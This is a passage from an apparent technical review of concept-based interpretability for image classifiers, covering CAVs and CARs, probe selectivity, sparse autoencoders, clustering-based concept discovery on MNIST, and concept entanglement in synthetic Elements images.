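Crabbé and van der Schaar attribute the weakness of CAVs in later layers to the smaller number of dimensions. They cite a theorem by Thomas Cover, which counts how many ways of labelling a set of points a flat boundary can reproduce. For n points in d dimensions that don't line up in any special way, the number is

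2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For the four animals in two dimensions this gives 14 of the 16 possible labellings, and the two exceptions are *striped* and *not striped*.

If each digit forms a tight cluster, we can treat the digits as ten points, with 1,024 ways to label each one as inside or outside a concept. A flat boundary can reproduce all of these labelings in 9 or more dimensions, but only 764 in 5 dimensions. A CAV in this network's 5-dimensional last hidden layer therefore could not represent about a quarter of all possible concepts made up of whole digits, while one in Walker's 64-number layer could represent them all. The advantage of CARs may partly reflect an unusually narrow network. Crabbé's published example code uses 42 numbers in that layer, so it would be easy to repeat the comparison without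 the bottleneck.

### Presence and sensitivity

The second experiment compared TCAR and TCAV scores from the last hidden layer with the true share of each class's images that have the concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar ran it on digits, heartbeats and birds, and report these correlations:

| Data | TCAR and true share | TCAV and true share |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
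| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

They conclude that TCAR scores reflect the association between classes and concepts more faithfully. But a TCAR score estimates the share of a class's images that contain the concept, so it ought to match the true share. A TCAV score measures whether a small step towards the concept favours the class, so it can be right without matching that share. In one of the networks that Goyal and colleagues trained on coloured bars, 60 per cent of the horizontal bars were red and colour had no effect on the network's answer. An accurate CAR for *red* would have given a TCAR score of 0.6, which describes the bars correctly but could mislead someone who wanted to know what the network relies on.

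The low TCAV score for curvature on the digit 2 may not be an error, even though every 2 counts as curved. Crabbé and van der Schaar define sensitivity using the probability of a class, which depends on the logits of competing classes as well as its own. If the closest competing classes for most 2s are 3 and 8, which are also curved, making a 2 more curved need not raise the probability that the network assigns to 2. The high TCAV score for yellow wings on the American crow, a black bird, is harder to justify.

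The MNIST correlation of 1.00 is also easier to achieve than it looks. The labels depend only on the digit, so every true share is 0 or 1. A classifier that correctly labels 80 per cent of each digit's images would score 0.8 where the concept is present and 0.2 where it is absent. Those scores would still have a correlation of exactly 1 with the true shares. A fairer comparison would use the share of images on the positive side of the CAV's boundary, which measures presence as TCAR does.

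It is also possible to measure sensitivity to a concept with a curved boundary. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, replace the fixed concept vector with the gradient of a function g that predicts the concept from the activations. The sensitivity of a logit z is then

∇g(h) · ∇z(h) / ‖∇g(h)‖².

In the animal example we can use g(h) = h₁h₂, which is 1 for striped animals and −1 for plain ones. Its gradient is (h₂, h₁), which is (1, 1) for tigers and (−1, −1) for zebras. The sensitivity of the correct logit is 2/2 = 1 for both, and −1 for lions and cows. Stripes now increase the correct logit for both striped animals, which no single vector could achieve. For a real network, Bai and colleagues obtain g by retraining some of the layers of a copy to predict the concept, so g may include calculations that the original network never performs.

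### Reading the stroke or reading the digit

Because the digit determines the concept labels in MNIST, a CAR for *loop* might recognise the five looped digits without responding to loops. There are 126 ways to split the ten digits into two groups of five, so fitting a CAR to each of the 125 splits other than *loop* would take little time. If most of these CARs were as accurate as the one for *loop*, the *loop* result would show only that the layer keeps the ten digits apart.

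Crabbé and van der Schaar shuffled the concept labels among the images 100 times and found that every MNIST concept classifier did significantly better with the real labels. This test doesn't rule out that a classifier has merely learned which digits belong to the concept. Such a classifier would pass easily, because shuffling gives different labels to images of the same digit.

The labels also make concepts appear related. Vertical line and curvature have exactly opposite labels, so the four concepts provide only three separate tests. All five looped digits are among the seven curved ones, so perfectly accurate CARs for loop and curvature would have an overlap of about 5/7, whatever the network had learned about shapes. Crabbé and van der Schaar report that these regions overlap, but they take this as a sign of how the network relates the two concepts.

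They also made heatmaps that credit each pixel with its contribution to the concept density. The maps for loop and curvature had a correlation of 0.71, which they consider sensible because both concepts involve curved strokes. The maps for vertical line and curvature had a correlation of −0.62. These two concepts are opposites, so with the same images and the same γ, their densities would have differed only in sign and the correlation would have been −1. The gap presumably comes from using different samples of images and tuning γ separately for each concept. Differences of that size between other pairs of concepts may therefore mean little.

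A stronger test would use labels for individual images, so that a CAR for *loop* would have to separate 2s with a loop from 2s with a plain corner. A CAR that did so would lose accuracy under the existing labels.

The heartbeat experiment comes closer to such a test. Each recording covers one heartbeat in 187 time steps, and the network learned only to distinguish normal beats from abnormal ones. The concepts were four categories of abnormal beat, such as premature ventricular beats, so a classifier can't tell them apart from the network's two classes alone. CARs recognised all four more accurately than CAVs. However, the categories might already be easy to distinguish in the raw signal, and the correlation of 0.99 is based on only eight combinations of class and concept.

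For the birds, Crabbé and van der Schaar retrained Inception v3 to recognise 200 species and fitted CARs for 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The CARs' accuracy averaged 93 per cent in the last hidden layer. As with the digits, they had chosen concepts with an unambiguous link to the classes, so a CAR could do well by recognising species. The CARs probably weren't recognising backgrounds, because placing the birds in front of random scenes lowered the correlation between TCAR scores and true shares only from 0.86 to 0.82.

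In a repeat of the accuracy test with ResNet-50, CARs reached 89 per cent and CAVs 87 per cent. The gap was larger for Inception v3, even though its last hidden layer has 2,048 numbers, enough for a flat boundary to split 200 tight clusters into any two groups. The number of dimensions therefore can't fully explain the advantage of CARs.

### What a flexible probe adds of its own

CARs are more flexible than CAVs, so part of their accuracy may come from the probe rather than the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect in ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible labels. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The labels had no pattern, so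 a probe could succeed only by memorising the label for each word.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The hidden layer improved accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on the real task and by 21.6 on the random one. Hewitt and Liang call the difference in the last column selectivity. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that low selectivity does not show what the probe relied on, so it isn't evidence that the property is absent.

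Control tasks have a weakness too, because a probe's ability to memorise words depends partly on how well the model separates them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the probes read a model with random weights. The 126 groupings of digits would have the same limitation, since any probe would do better on them in a layer that separates the digits well.

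Flexible probes don't always find more than linear ones. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compared a linear probe with a one-hidden-layer probe in small networks that process sequences. The linear probe's accuracy was 0.961 in one case and 0.804 in another, and the flexible probe's was 0.969 and 0.852. In a third case, the linear probe reached only 0.560 and the flexible one 0.525. Crabbé and van der Schaar themselves used a linear kernel for prostate cancer grades in a network trained on medical records, and accuracy was between 90 and 100 per cent.

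With a radial kernel, the number γ limits how much a CAR can memorise. If γ is very large, the kernel is close to zero for any two different images, and the CAR shrinks to small regions around the probe images. Testing on new images reveals this overfitting. On MNIST, a CAR with a Matérn kernel classified every training image correctly but did worse on new images than one with a Gaussian kernel. Testing on new images can't reveal whether a CAR has memorised which digits belong to the concept, because the new images show the same ten digits.

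In the animal example, a probe with two ReLU units is enough to detect stripes. The expression

max(0, h₁ + h₂) + max(0, −h₁ − h₂) − 1

is 1 for tigers and zebras and −1 for lions and cows. If the two activations came from an early layer, a later layer of the network could do the same calculation and use the result. In the last hidden layer this is impossible, because the only remaining step is a weighted sum for each animal. The network has kept the four animals apart, but it was the person labelling the images who put tigers and zebras in the same group.

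## Can concepts be found without naming them first?

Every method described so far starts with a person who chooses a concept and labels images with it. In concept discovery, an algorithm first looks for structure in the activations, and a person then looks at the matching images and names it. The two main methods are clustering, which sorts images into groups with similar activations, and dictionary learning, which looks for a set of vectors whose weighted sums reproduce the activations of any image.

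### Clustering the images that activate one unit

Single units often respond to several unrelated things. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, used clustering to find a separate vector for each. They worked with Inception v3 and 130 photographs from each ImageNet class. In a layer near the end of the network, they averaged each filter's activations over all positions, which gave 2,048 numbers per photograph. For each unit, the method has four steps:

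1. Take the 100 photographs that activate the unit most strongly.
2. Compare their full lists of 2,048 numbers, and keep merging the closest groups of photographs until the remaining groups are further apart than a chosen threshold. This settles the number of groups.
3. Sort the photographs again into that number of groups with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest group average, recomputes the averages and repeats. Discard outliers and any group with fewer than five photographs.
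4. Average the activations in each group and scale the result to length 1. This is the concept vector.

Unit 35 responded to apples and to sports scenes, and the method produced a vector for each. Three pictures of nets formed another group, which was too small to keep. Unit 1 responded to underwater scenes. These split into scuba divers and general scenes such as coral at one threshold, but stayed together at a higher one. Whether *scuba diver* counts as a separate concept therefore depends on the threshold the researcher chooses.

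Eight people, three of them experts, checked the results. In four questions, they had to spot the photograph that belonged to a different concept vector from the others, and nobody made a mistake. They accepted the researchers' labels 97 per cent of the time. The groups of photographs make sense to people, but the test doesn't measure whether the classifier treats the groups differently.

O'Mahony and colleagues also report that photographs project much further along a concept vector than along the unit's own axis. This is guaranteed for the photographs in the group, because step 4 picks the direction of their average and, as with concept boundary vectors, that direction gives the highest average dot product.

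A group's average also contains whatever all photographs have in common. In *The Deleuzian Representation Hypothesis*, Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025) instead cluster the differences between activations, so anything two inputs share cancels out. They tested the method on five models and three kinds of data.

### Why clusters are easier to classify than concepts

For small networks, the most direct comparison of discovered and chosen concepts is a pilot on MNIST, *In Search of Meaning* (Bíla and Farkaš, 2025). They fitted CARs, which are regions whose boundaries can be curved, to four chosen concepts in each layer of a three-layer convolutional network. They then clustered the same activations, without fixing the number of clusters in advance, and fitted a CAR to each cluster. Average accuracy on test images was higher for the clusters than for the chosen concepts, and both averages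 rose towards the output. The paper reports these accuracies only in a graph.

*Contrasting Human and Emergent Concepts in Image Classifiers* (Farkaš and Bila, 2025), a later summary, takes the higher accuracy as a sign that clusters may capture patterns that human labels miss. The simpler explanation given in the pilot is that the points in a cluster lie close together, while the images of a chosen concept may be scattered across the latent space.

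This advantage is built into the comparison, as k-means shows most clearly. It puts a point h in the group with average a, rather than the group with average b, if

‖h − a‖² < ‖h − b‖².

Multiplying out and cancelling ‖h‖² gives

2(a − b) · h > ‖a‖² − ‖b‖².

K-means separates two clusters with a flat boundary, so a linear classifier can reproduce the two groups without error, whatever the activations are. For example, a thousand points spread evenly from 0 to 10 have no groups, but k-means would split them near 5, and a classifier could then predict the "clusters" almost perfectly. Bíla and Farkaš used hierarchical clustering, whose boundaries need not be flat. But a CAR also works with distances between activations, so the classifier still uses the same information that produced the labels.

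Predicting clusters with high accuracy is not evidence that the network has concepts of its own. In the last hidden layer of a good digit classifier, the clusters may just be the ten digits. A fairer test would be to cluster one network's activations and try to predict those clusters from the activations of a second network, trained from different random initial weights.

### Sparse autoencoders

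Clustering assigns each image to one group, but a digit can be thick, slanted and looped at the same time. A sparse autoencoder allows for this by describing an image's activations as a sum of several vectors. It is a second network, trained on the activations of the first without any labels. Its encoder computes a strength for each of M features,

fⱼ = max(0, eⱼ · h + bⱼ),

and its decoder uses these strengths to rebuild the activations:

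ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M.

The vectors d₁ to d_M are the dictionary, and c is a constant vector. M is usually larger than the number of units. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that keeps most strengths at zero. The dictionary vectors have a fixed length, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making the vectors longer and the strengths smaller.

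For example, if h = (3, 4), c = (0, 0) and the dictionary contains the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the first two vectors rebuild h exactly with strengths 3 and 4, at a penalty of 7λ. The third alone also rebuilds it exactly, with strength 5 and a penalty of 5λ. A dictionary with a vector for each common pattern therefore has a lower loss than one that builds every pattern from the same few vectors.

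The penalty also makes the strengths too small. If only the third vector is active, the loss is (5 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 5 − λ/2 instead of 5. *Position* (2025), a paper that recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts, describes an alternative called TopK, which drops the penalty, keeps the K largest strengths and sets the others to zero.

A dictionary larger than the number of units makes sense if the network uses superposition, representing more properties than it has units. A layer of 64 units can have at most 64 directions at right angles to one another, but it can have many more that are nearly at right angles. Properties represented by these directions interfere with one another only slightly if few of them occur together.

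After training, a person names a feature by looking at the images in which it is strongest. The feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, where eⱼ · h + bⱼ is above zero, so it is a linear classifier without a label. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single feature can therefore pick out a concept exactly only if the concept's convex hull (the shape of a rubber band stretched around its points) does not meet the hull of all the other points. Compact clusters at the edge of the data easily satisfy this condition.

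The striped animals in the square do not, because their hull crosses that of the plain ones at the centre. But two features can succeed together. The strengths

max(0, h₁ − h₂ + 1) and max(0, h₂ − h₁ + 1)

are both 1 for tigers and zebras, while one of them is zero for lions and the other is zero for cows. Stripes are present exactly when both features are active, although neither feature alone means *striped*. In a test on artificial two-dimensional points, Zhang and colleagues tried to pick out a cluster surrounded by others. The best single feature had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that is at most 1) of 0.405, and a combination of seven reached 0.887. Their other tests used the outputs of large models, not small classifiers.

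### Templates in MNIST networks

Anthropic's interpretability team tried dictionary learning on MNIST classifiers before turning to language models, and described the results in a January 2024 note. The team asked readers to treat the note like preliminary experiments that a colleague mentions at a lab meeting.

The team had expected MNIST to be the easier problem. In a network without a hidden layer, the weights show directly which pixels count for or against each digit. Adding even one hidden layer makes the units hard to interpret, and the team knew of no explanation of how such a network recognises digits.

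The networks were fully connected rather than convolutional, with one to three layers of 16 to 64 units each. The team tried several dictionary-learning algorithms with many settings. The features often looked interpretable, and each matched a single digit. Many digits had several features, for slightly different ways of drawing them. The features also had matching effects on the logits, so a feature for 0 raised the probability of 0.

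This suggested that the networks compare each image with a collection of templates. A network without a hidden layer can have only one general template per digit, so having several per digit would be a natural improvement. Templates also suit superposition, because each image contains only one digit, so templates for different digits should rarely be active together.

The team had also considered whether features would stand for parts of digits, such as edges, lines, or loops in particular positions, but found none that did. The team would expect such features in the early layers of a convolutional network, so the result may not apply to networks like Walker's.

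The note leaves open whether the templates were "true features" or only clusters of similar images. One reason for doubt was that the team found no "elbow" in the reconstruction error, either for the number of features or for sparsity. If a layer represented exactly 50 features, the error should fall steeply as the dictionary grows to 50 vectors and then level off. Instead, a low error required either about as many features as there were images in the dataset, which is close to memorising the images one by one, or many active features per image, which gives up the sparsity that makes the features readable.

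For the team, the best evidence that the features were real was their effect on the logits, which it measured by multiplying each feature's vector by the output weights. But clusters of similar images would pass this test too. Suppose the network correctly classifies every image in a group of 0s. Then w₀ · h + b₀ is greater than w₂ · h + b₂ for each of them, and the same is true of the group's average m:

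w₀ · m + b₀ > w₂ · m + b₂.

A vector that points to a group of 0s will therefore tend to favour the logit for 0, even if the group plays no special part in the network's calculation.

Templates can also appear when there is no classifier at all. Oursland (2026), in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, trained a single layer of 64 features on MNIST images. The main part of its loss is

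−log(exp(−d₁) + exp(−d₂) + … + exp(−d₆₄)),

where dⱼ is the image's distance from feature j. The loss is low if at least one feature is close to the image. Each feature's distance gets a gradient equal to the feature's share of the sum in brackets. With two features at distances of 0 and 2, for example, the shares are 0.88 and 0.12. This makes the model a form of clustering in which an image can belong partly to several groups. Two further terms in the loss keep features from becoming constant or copying one another.

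The resulting features were whole-digit templates, with several variants per digit. A classifier using them reached 93.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 90.3 per cent for a standard sparse autoencoder. Handwritten digits evidently group this way on their own, so finding the same groups in a classifier's activations doesn't show that the classifier matches templates.

The concepts found also depend on the method. According to *Position*, early sparse autoencoders trained directly on images such as MNIST digits found edges, which are parts rather than wholes. It would help to know whether Anthropic's templates recur in networks trained from different random starting weights, and whether they appear in untrained ones.

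### Networks trained to show their concepts

Another approach is to make the network discover concepts while it learns to classify. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, describe such a network, called BotCL. Unlike a concept embedding model, it needs no concept labels. It searches the picture for k learned patterns and gives each a value t between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). The score for class c is a weighted sum of these values and nothing else:

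s_c = w_c1 t₁ + w_c2 t₂ + … + w_ck t_k.

The training loss has terms that push the values towards 0 or 1, make each concept look similar across images, and make the concepts look different from one another. For MNIST, a decoder must also redraw the digit from the k values alone.

With 20 concepts, BotCL classified 98.3 per cent of MNIST test images correctly, against 98.8 per cent for an ordinary small convolutional network. The concepts resembled parts of digits. Of the five most frequent concepts, 0 and 9 shared three and differed only in the one for the lower end of the 9's vertical stroke. When Wang and colleagues set that concept to zero, the decoder drew something like a 0. Another concept marked the gap in a 7 where a further stroke would complete a circle. Without this concept, the decoder drew something closer to a 9.

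These drawings show how the decoder uses a concept, while the class weights directly show how the classifier uses it. Setting t₂ to zero lowers the score for class c by exactly w_c2 t₂. But Wang and colleagues found that the concept values encoded more than presence or absence, such as the area a concept covers, and that accuracy fell when training forced the values closer to 0 or 1.

Twenty people per MNIST concept chose phrases to describe the highlighted parts of the images. They found something consistent in 82.5 per cent of cases, compared with 100 per cent for parts that the researchers had marked by hand and 12.2 per cent for random scribbles. Two people chose the same phrase for a BotCL concept 58.1 per cent of the time.

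Synthetic pictures allowed a check against known concepts. Each picture contained some of 15 shapes, and combinations of five of these shapes determined the classes. Wang and colleagues compared BotCL with k-means, which they applied to the activations at each position in the picture. Completeness measures how well a concept covers its shape across the dataset, and purity measures whether it covers only that shape:

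| Method | Number of concepts | Completeness | Purity | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BotCL | 5 | 0.618 | 0.453 | 0.835 |
| BotCL | 15 | 0.925 | 0.744 | 0.998 |
| k-means | 5 | 0.630 | 0.724 | 0.652 |
| k-means | 15 | 0.816 | 0.978 | 0.747 |

In an experiment with ResNet-18, which is far larger than the MNIST network, BotCL classified almost perfectly with 15 concepts, but those concepts often mixed several shapes. K-means found purer concepts that were much less useful for classification. So a network can depend entirely on the concepts it discovers without those concepts matching the ones a person would list. The user must also choose the number of concepts, k, and training tends to fail if k is too large.

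Sangari Abiz, Hosseini and Araabi (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability of Sparse Latent Representations with Class Information*, also trained a model on MNIST to produce readable concepts, but their model redraws digits instead of classifying them. For each image, an encoder estimates the probability that each latent dimension is in use, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the few dimensions that are. The new part of the method penalizes the model when images of the same digit use different dimensions. For one dimension and two images, the penalty ranges from zero, when the probabilities are equal, to log 2 (about 0.69), when one image certainly uses the dimension and the other certainly doesn't.

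To find out what a dimension meant, Sangari Abiz and colleagues changed its value and looked at the redrawn digits. For all digits, one dimension controlled stroke thickness and another controlled slant. A third moved the point where the strokes of a 4 or a 9 cross, and a fourth changed the size of the lower loop or curve in 3, 5 and 8. Without the new penalty, the model learned slant but no thickness dimension shared by all digits. With the penalty, images of the same digit also used more consistent dimensions, but the model was trained to do this, so the result is not independent evidence of success.

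Both models found concepts that were closer to parts and properties than Anthropic's templates were. But each model was trained to find such concepts, and neither shows what an ordinary classifier has learned. Their concepts had to contain enough information to redraw the digit, while an ordinary classifier can discard whatever doesn't help it choose a class.

### Curved families of features

Slant and thickness vary continuously, which causes a problem for sparse autoencoders. Suppose a layer represents the angle of a stroke as a position on a circle of radius 1. Four vectors, pointing up, down, left and right, could rebuild every point exactly with at most two active at a time. But for a point halfway between two neighboring vectors, their strengths would add up to 1.41, while a single vector pointing at it would need a strength of only 1. The sparsity penalty grows with the total strength,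 so it is lower with more vectors, each covering a short arc.

If only one vector may be active at a time, n evenly spaced vectors leave an average squared error of

1/2 − (n / 4π) sin(2π / n).

The error is 0.18 for a dictionary of 4 vectors, 0.05 for 8 and 0.006 for 24. It keeps shrinking as the dictionary grows, and no number of vectors stands out as the true one.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained sparse autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 features on such a circle. The features divided it into arcs, and the total loss kept falling until there were dozens of them. They worry that a common manifold, here meaning a curved family of activations like the circle, could use up most of a dictionary. In one simulation, a dictionary with room for 100 million features found only 3 million distinct ones. However,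 when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss levelled off early and the autoencoders did not divide the manifold in this way. The paper leaves open which case is typical of real networks.

This gives another possible reason for the missing elbow in the MNIST study. If the slant of 6s varies continuously, a larger dictionary could always reduce the error by using templates that each cover a narrower range of slants. These templates would be slices of one continuous family rather than separate features or clusters.

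Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways a sparse autoencoder can represent a manifold. It can capture the manifold with a small, fixed set of vectors that are active together, shatter it into separate pieces with one feature each, or dilute it across many overlapping features. They tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals, in a space of 128 dimensions. The autoencoders captured manifolds best when about four features could be active at once.

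They then trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1-8B, a language model that represents ideas such as years and temperatures along curves. None of the autoencoders captured the curves compactly. Individual features responded to a stretch of years, or to every year with the same last digit. Grouping features by when they were active recovered the curves better than grouping them by the similarity of their vectors. Someone who inspects features one at a time could easily miss that they belong together.

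The block-sparse featurizers in *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) change the dictionary itself by dividing the strengths into blocks z₁, z₂ and so on. Each block is a short list of numbers that may be negative. Two of the three versions keep the k blocks with the greatest length ‖z‖ and set the others to zero. A block's length shows how strongly the concept is present, and the numbers inside it show which variant. For the circle, one block of two numbers is enough. The blocks (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same length but stand for different angles.

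On artificial sums of known manifolds, the three versions of the new method recovered between 93 and 97 per cent of the variance of each manifold's contribution, while a TopK sparse autoencoder recovered about 53 per cent. The test favours the new method because the artificial data have exactly the structure it assumes. But Fel, Kowal and Byun point out in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that the sparse autoencoder did worse even though it could use its best several vectors against each single block.

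The clearest case in a trained classifier comes from InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). Earlier researchers had found separate units, and later separate sparse autoencoder features, for curves at different angles, but Fel and colleagues found a single block that covered all angles. Three patterns accounted for 89 per cent of the block's variation: one repeating every 360 degrees (59 per cent), one every 180 degrees (18 per cent) and one every 120 degrees (12 per cent). In DINOv3, a large vision model, blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when they could use up to 16.

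None of the studies of curved families tested a small classifier. Anthropic's MNIST networks would be a good place to start. If the templates for a digit are slices of a continuous family, one block with a few dimensions should replace many of them, and an elbow might appear once the dictionary has enough blocks. If the templates are separate clusters, blocks should offer little advantage over single vectors.

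## When does a concept vector mean something other than its label?

Researchers name a concept vector after the label on its probe images, but the calculation includes no test of whether that name is right. A vector labelled *red* points towards whatever distinguishes the red images from the others in that layer, which could be redness, a shape that red objects tend to have, the place where they appear, or the scenery around them. Measuring such errors requires pictures whose contents are fully known. For *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that draws such pictures and called the dataset Elements.

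### The Elements images

Each picture contains four objects. The program sets every object's colour, brightness, size, shape, texture and position. The simple version has three colours (red, green and blue), four shapes (square, circle, triangle and plus) and three textures (spots, stripes and solid), which makes ten concepts. There are 69 classes, one for each combination of two or three concepts of different kinds, such as *striped triangle* or *spotted red square*. One picture can belong to many classes.

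To recognise a striped triangle, the network has to find stripes and a triangle in the same place, since a striped circle next to a solid triangle doesn't count. Nicolson and colleagues used a small network with six convolutional layers, average pooling and one linear layer. It classified 99.98 per cent of new images correctly on a version of the dataset with more colours and shapes. They reason that a network this accurate must use each concept as the class definitions require, so they can tell from the definitions which concepts should matter. This reasoning is weaker if two concepts often occur together, because the network could then use one in place of the other.

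### When *red* also means *triangle*

Nicolson and colleagues call a concept vector entangled with a second concept if every image containing the second concept has a higher dot product with the vector than every image that lacks that concept. Few real vectors meet this condition even for their own concept, because the classifiers that produce them are typically only 80 to 95 per cent accurate. In practice, the researchers compare cosine similarities between concept vectors, averaged over 30 vectors per concept, each trained with different random negative images.

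They trained networks on three versions of the dataset:

- In E1, all combinations of colour, shape and texture are equally likely.
- In E2, only triangles can be red, but triangles can also be green or blue.
- In E3, every triangle is red and every red object is a triangle.

The vectors for *red* and *triangle* had no positive association in E1 and a small one in E2. In E3 they were almost as similar as two vectors for the same concept.

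The probe images alone would produce much of this rise. The positive images for *red* show four red objects, with shapes and textures that occur in the dataset. In E2 those objects can only be triangles. In E3 the positive images for *red* and for *triangle* both show four red triangles, so the two concept vectors are nearly the same, even in an untrained network. The E3 result therefore doesn't show that the network has merged the two concepts. One could test the network separately by computing the *red* vector of the E2-trained network from E1's images, which include red squares and circles.

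The vectors for different colours had negative cosine similarities. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the *red* vector also means "not blue" and "not green", and suggest that training favours opposed directions for concepts that exclude each other. The comparison images offer a simpler explanation. Suppose we use differences of means, and the average m̄ over random images is the average of the means for the three colours. Then

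(m_red − m̄) + (m_green − m̄) + (m_blue − m̄) = 0.

Three vectors of equal length can add up to zero only if they are 120 degrees apart, which gives a cosine similarity of −1/2. For k such vectors, one per colour, the average similarity between pairs is −1/(k − 1), or −1/5 for six colours. This fits the paper's observation that the negative similarities were weaker with six colours. The *red* vector means "not blue" partly because the researchers compared red images with a mixture that included blue ones.

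Entanglement also affects TCAV scores. For the class *striped triangle*, only *stripes* and *triangle* had high scores across several layers in E1. In E2, *red* had a high score too, although the class isn't defined by colour.

### Did the network rely on red?

Nicolson and colleagues consider the score for *red* misleading. Of 5,000 test images, 2,374 contained a striped triangle, and the network classified all of them correctly, so its true error rate on such images is very likely below 0.13 per cent. A network that required redness would have missed the green and blue striped triangles.

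This is good evidence that the network doesn't need red, but it might still use it. Every red object in E2 is a triangle, so redness is perfect evidence of a triangle. A network that classified anything with three corners or any red as a triangle would make no mistakes on E2's images. Redness could also raise the logit of a picture that the network would classify correctly anyway. In both cases, a high TCAV score for *red* would be accurate.

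A striped red square would test whether the network uses colour. E2 contains none, but the program can easily draw one. If the network classified the square as a striped triangle, it would be using colour. Recolouring striped triangles and measuring the change in the logit, as Goyal and colleagues did with coloured bars, would detect a weaker influence.

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that a correlation in the test pictures alone can make an irrelevant concept look important. The researchers trained a network on photographs of skin conditions, then added an artificial microscope-lens mark to some of the test pictures. The network had never seen the mark, so it could not have learned to treat it as a sign of melanoma. But as the researchers raised the correlation between mark and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94, a linear classifier's score for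 the mark rose to as much as 12 per cent of the total for all concepts and classes. Scores based on two kinds of CAV stayed high.

Their own method, ICON, analyses all the labelled concepts and classes together to estimate how much of the variation in a layer's activations each one explains. If several could explain the same variation, it attributes that variation to the strongest. In the last two layers, it attributed less than 1 per cent of the variation to the mark.

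Rane and colleagues also tested ICON on synthetic pictures, where they could change one concept at a time and measure its true share of the variation. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match with the true shares) to 1 (complete disagreement), ICON's errors in the two layers before the output were 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best alternatives. The comparison somewhat favours ICON, because it measures error against shares of variation, which are what ICON estimates. In a dataset like E3, no method of this kind could separate *red* from *triangle*, since no picture contains one without the other.

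### Cues that nobody labelled

To detect entanglement, Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing the vectors of related concepts to see whether their similarities make sense. They also warn that a high TCAV score may be due to a different, entangled concept. But the comparison requires a vector for that other concept. If nobody had labelled triangles in E2, there would have been no reason to suspect the *red* vector. ICON can't identify a missing concept either, but it measures how much variation the supplied concepts leave unexplained. A large remainder may mean that a concept is missing, or that the layer encodes one of the supplied concepts in a way that a linear method can't capture.

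High accuracy on new images doesn't rule out that a classifier relies on an unlabelled cue, as Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed with 148 concepts in ResNet50. For *horse*, they trained an ordinary linear classifier, collected 50 pictures without horses that it had labelled as horses, and trained a second classifier with those pictures as its positive examples. Across all concepts, these second classifiers detected the concept with 74 per cent accuracy, despite having no examples of it to learn from. The ordinary classifiers reached 81 per cent, and guessing would give 50.

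The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between *sink* and *toilet*. Some of this similarity follows from the selection, because the 50 pictures were those that scored highly along the first vector. But the researchers also generated images that matched the vector for *car* as closely as possible, and these contained patches of road and vegetation. If v is the first vector and u the second, both of length 1, then

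v − (u · v)u

is what remains of v after removing everything it shares with u. Images generated from this remainder showed much less road and vegetation.

Forcing vectors apart is another possible remedy. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, compute the vectors for all concepts together and add the penalty

α‖CCᵀ − I‖²,

where each row of C is a concept vector of length 1. The entries of CCᵀ are the cosine similarities, and I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the penalty is zero when all the vectors are at right angles. The researchers tried this on computer-drawn birds in which each type of beak came with a particular type of tail 70 per cent of the time. The vectors became nearly perpendicular and still detected their concepts almost as well as before. If α is too large, however, the method produces arbitrary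 perpendicular directions. Perpendicular vectors can also still have the wrong labels. With E3's images, the penalty would push the vectors for *red* and *triangle* apart, but no picture in the dataset could show which of them, if either, stood for red.

### The same concept in different layers

A TCAV score describes one layer, but people usually want to know about the whole network. Nicolson and colleagues therefore asked whether vectors for the same concept in two layers have the same effect. Let f be the calculation that turns an earlier layer's activations a into those of a later layer. A vector u in the earlier layer and a vector v in the later one are consistent if

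f(a + u) = f(a) + v

for every image.

Even a single ReLU can make the same step u change the output by different amounts for different inputs. Suppose u raises a unit by 2. If the unit starts at 1, its output after the ReLU rises from 1 to 3. If it starts at −1, the output rises from 0 to 1. If it starts at −3, the output stays at 0. The changes are 2, 1 and 0, so no single v matches all three.

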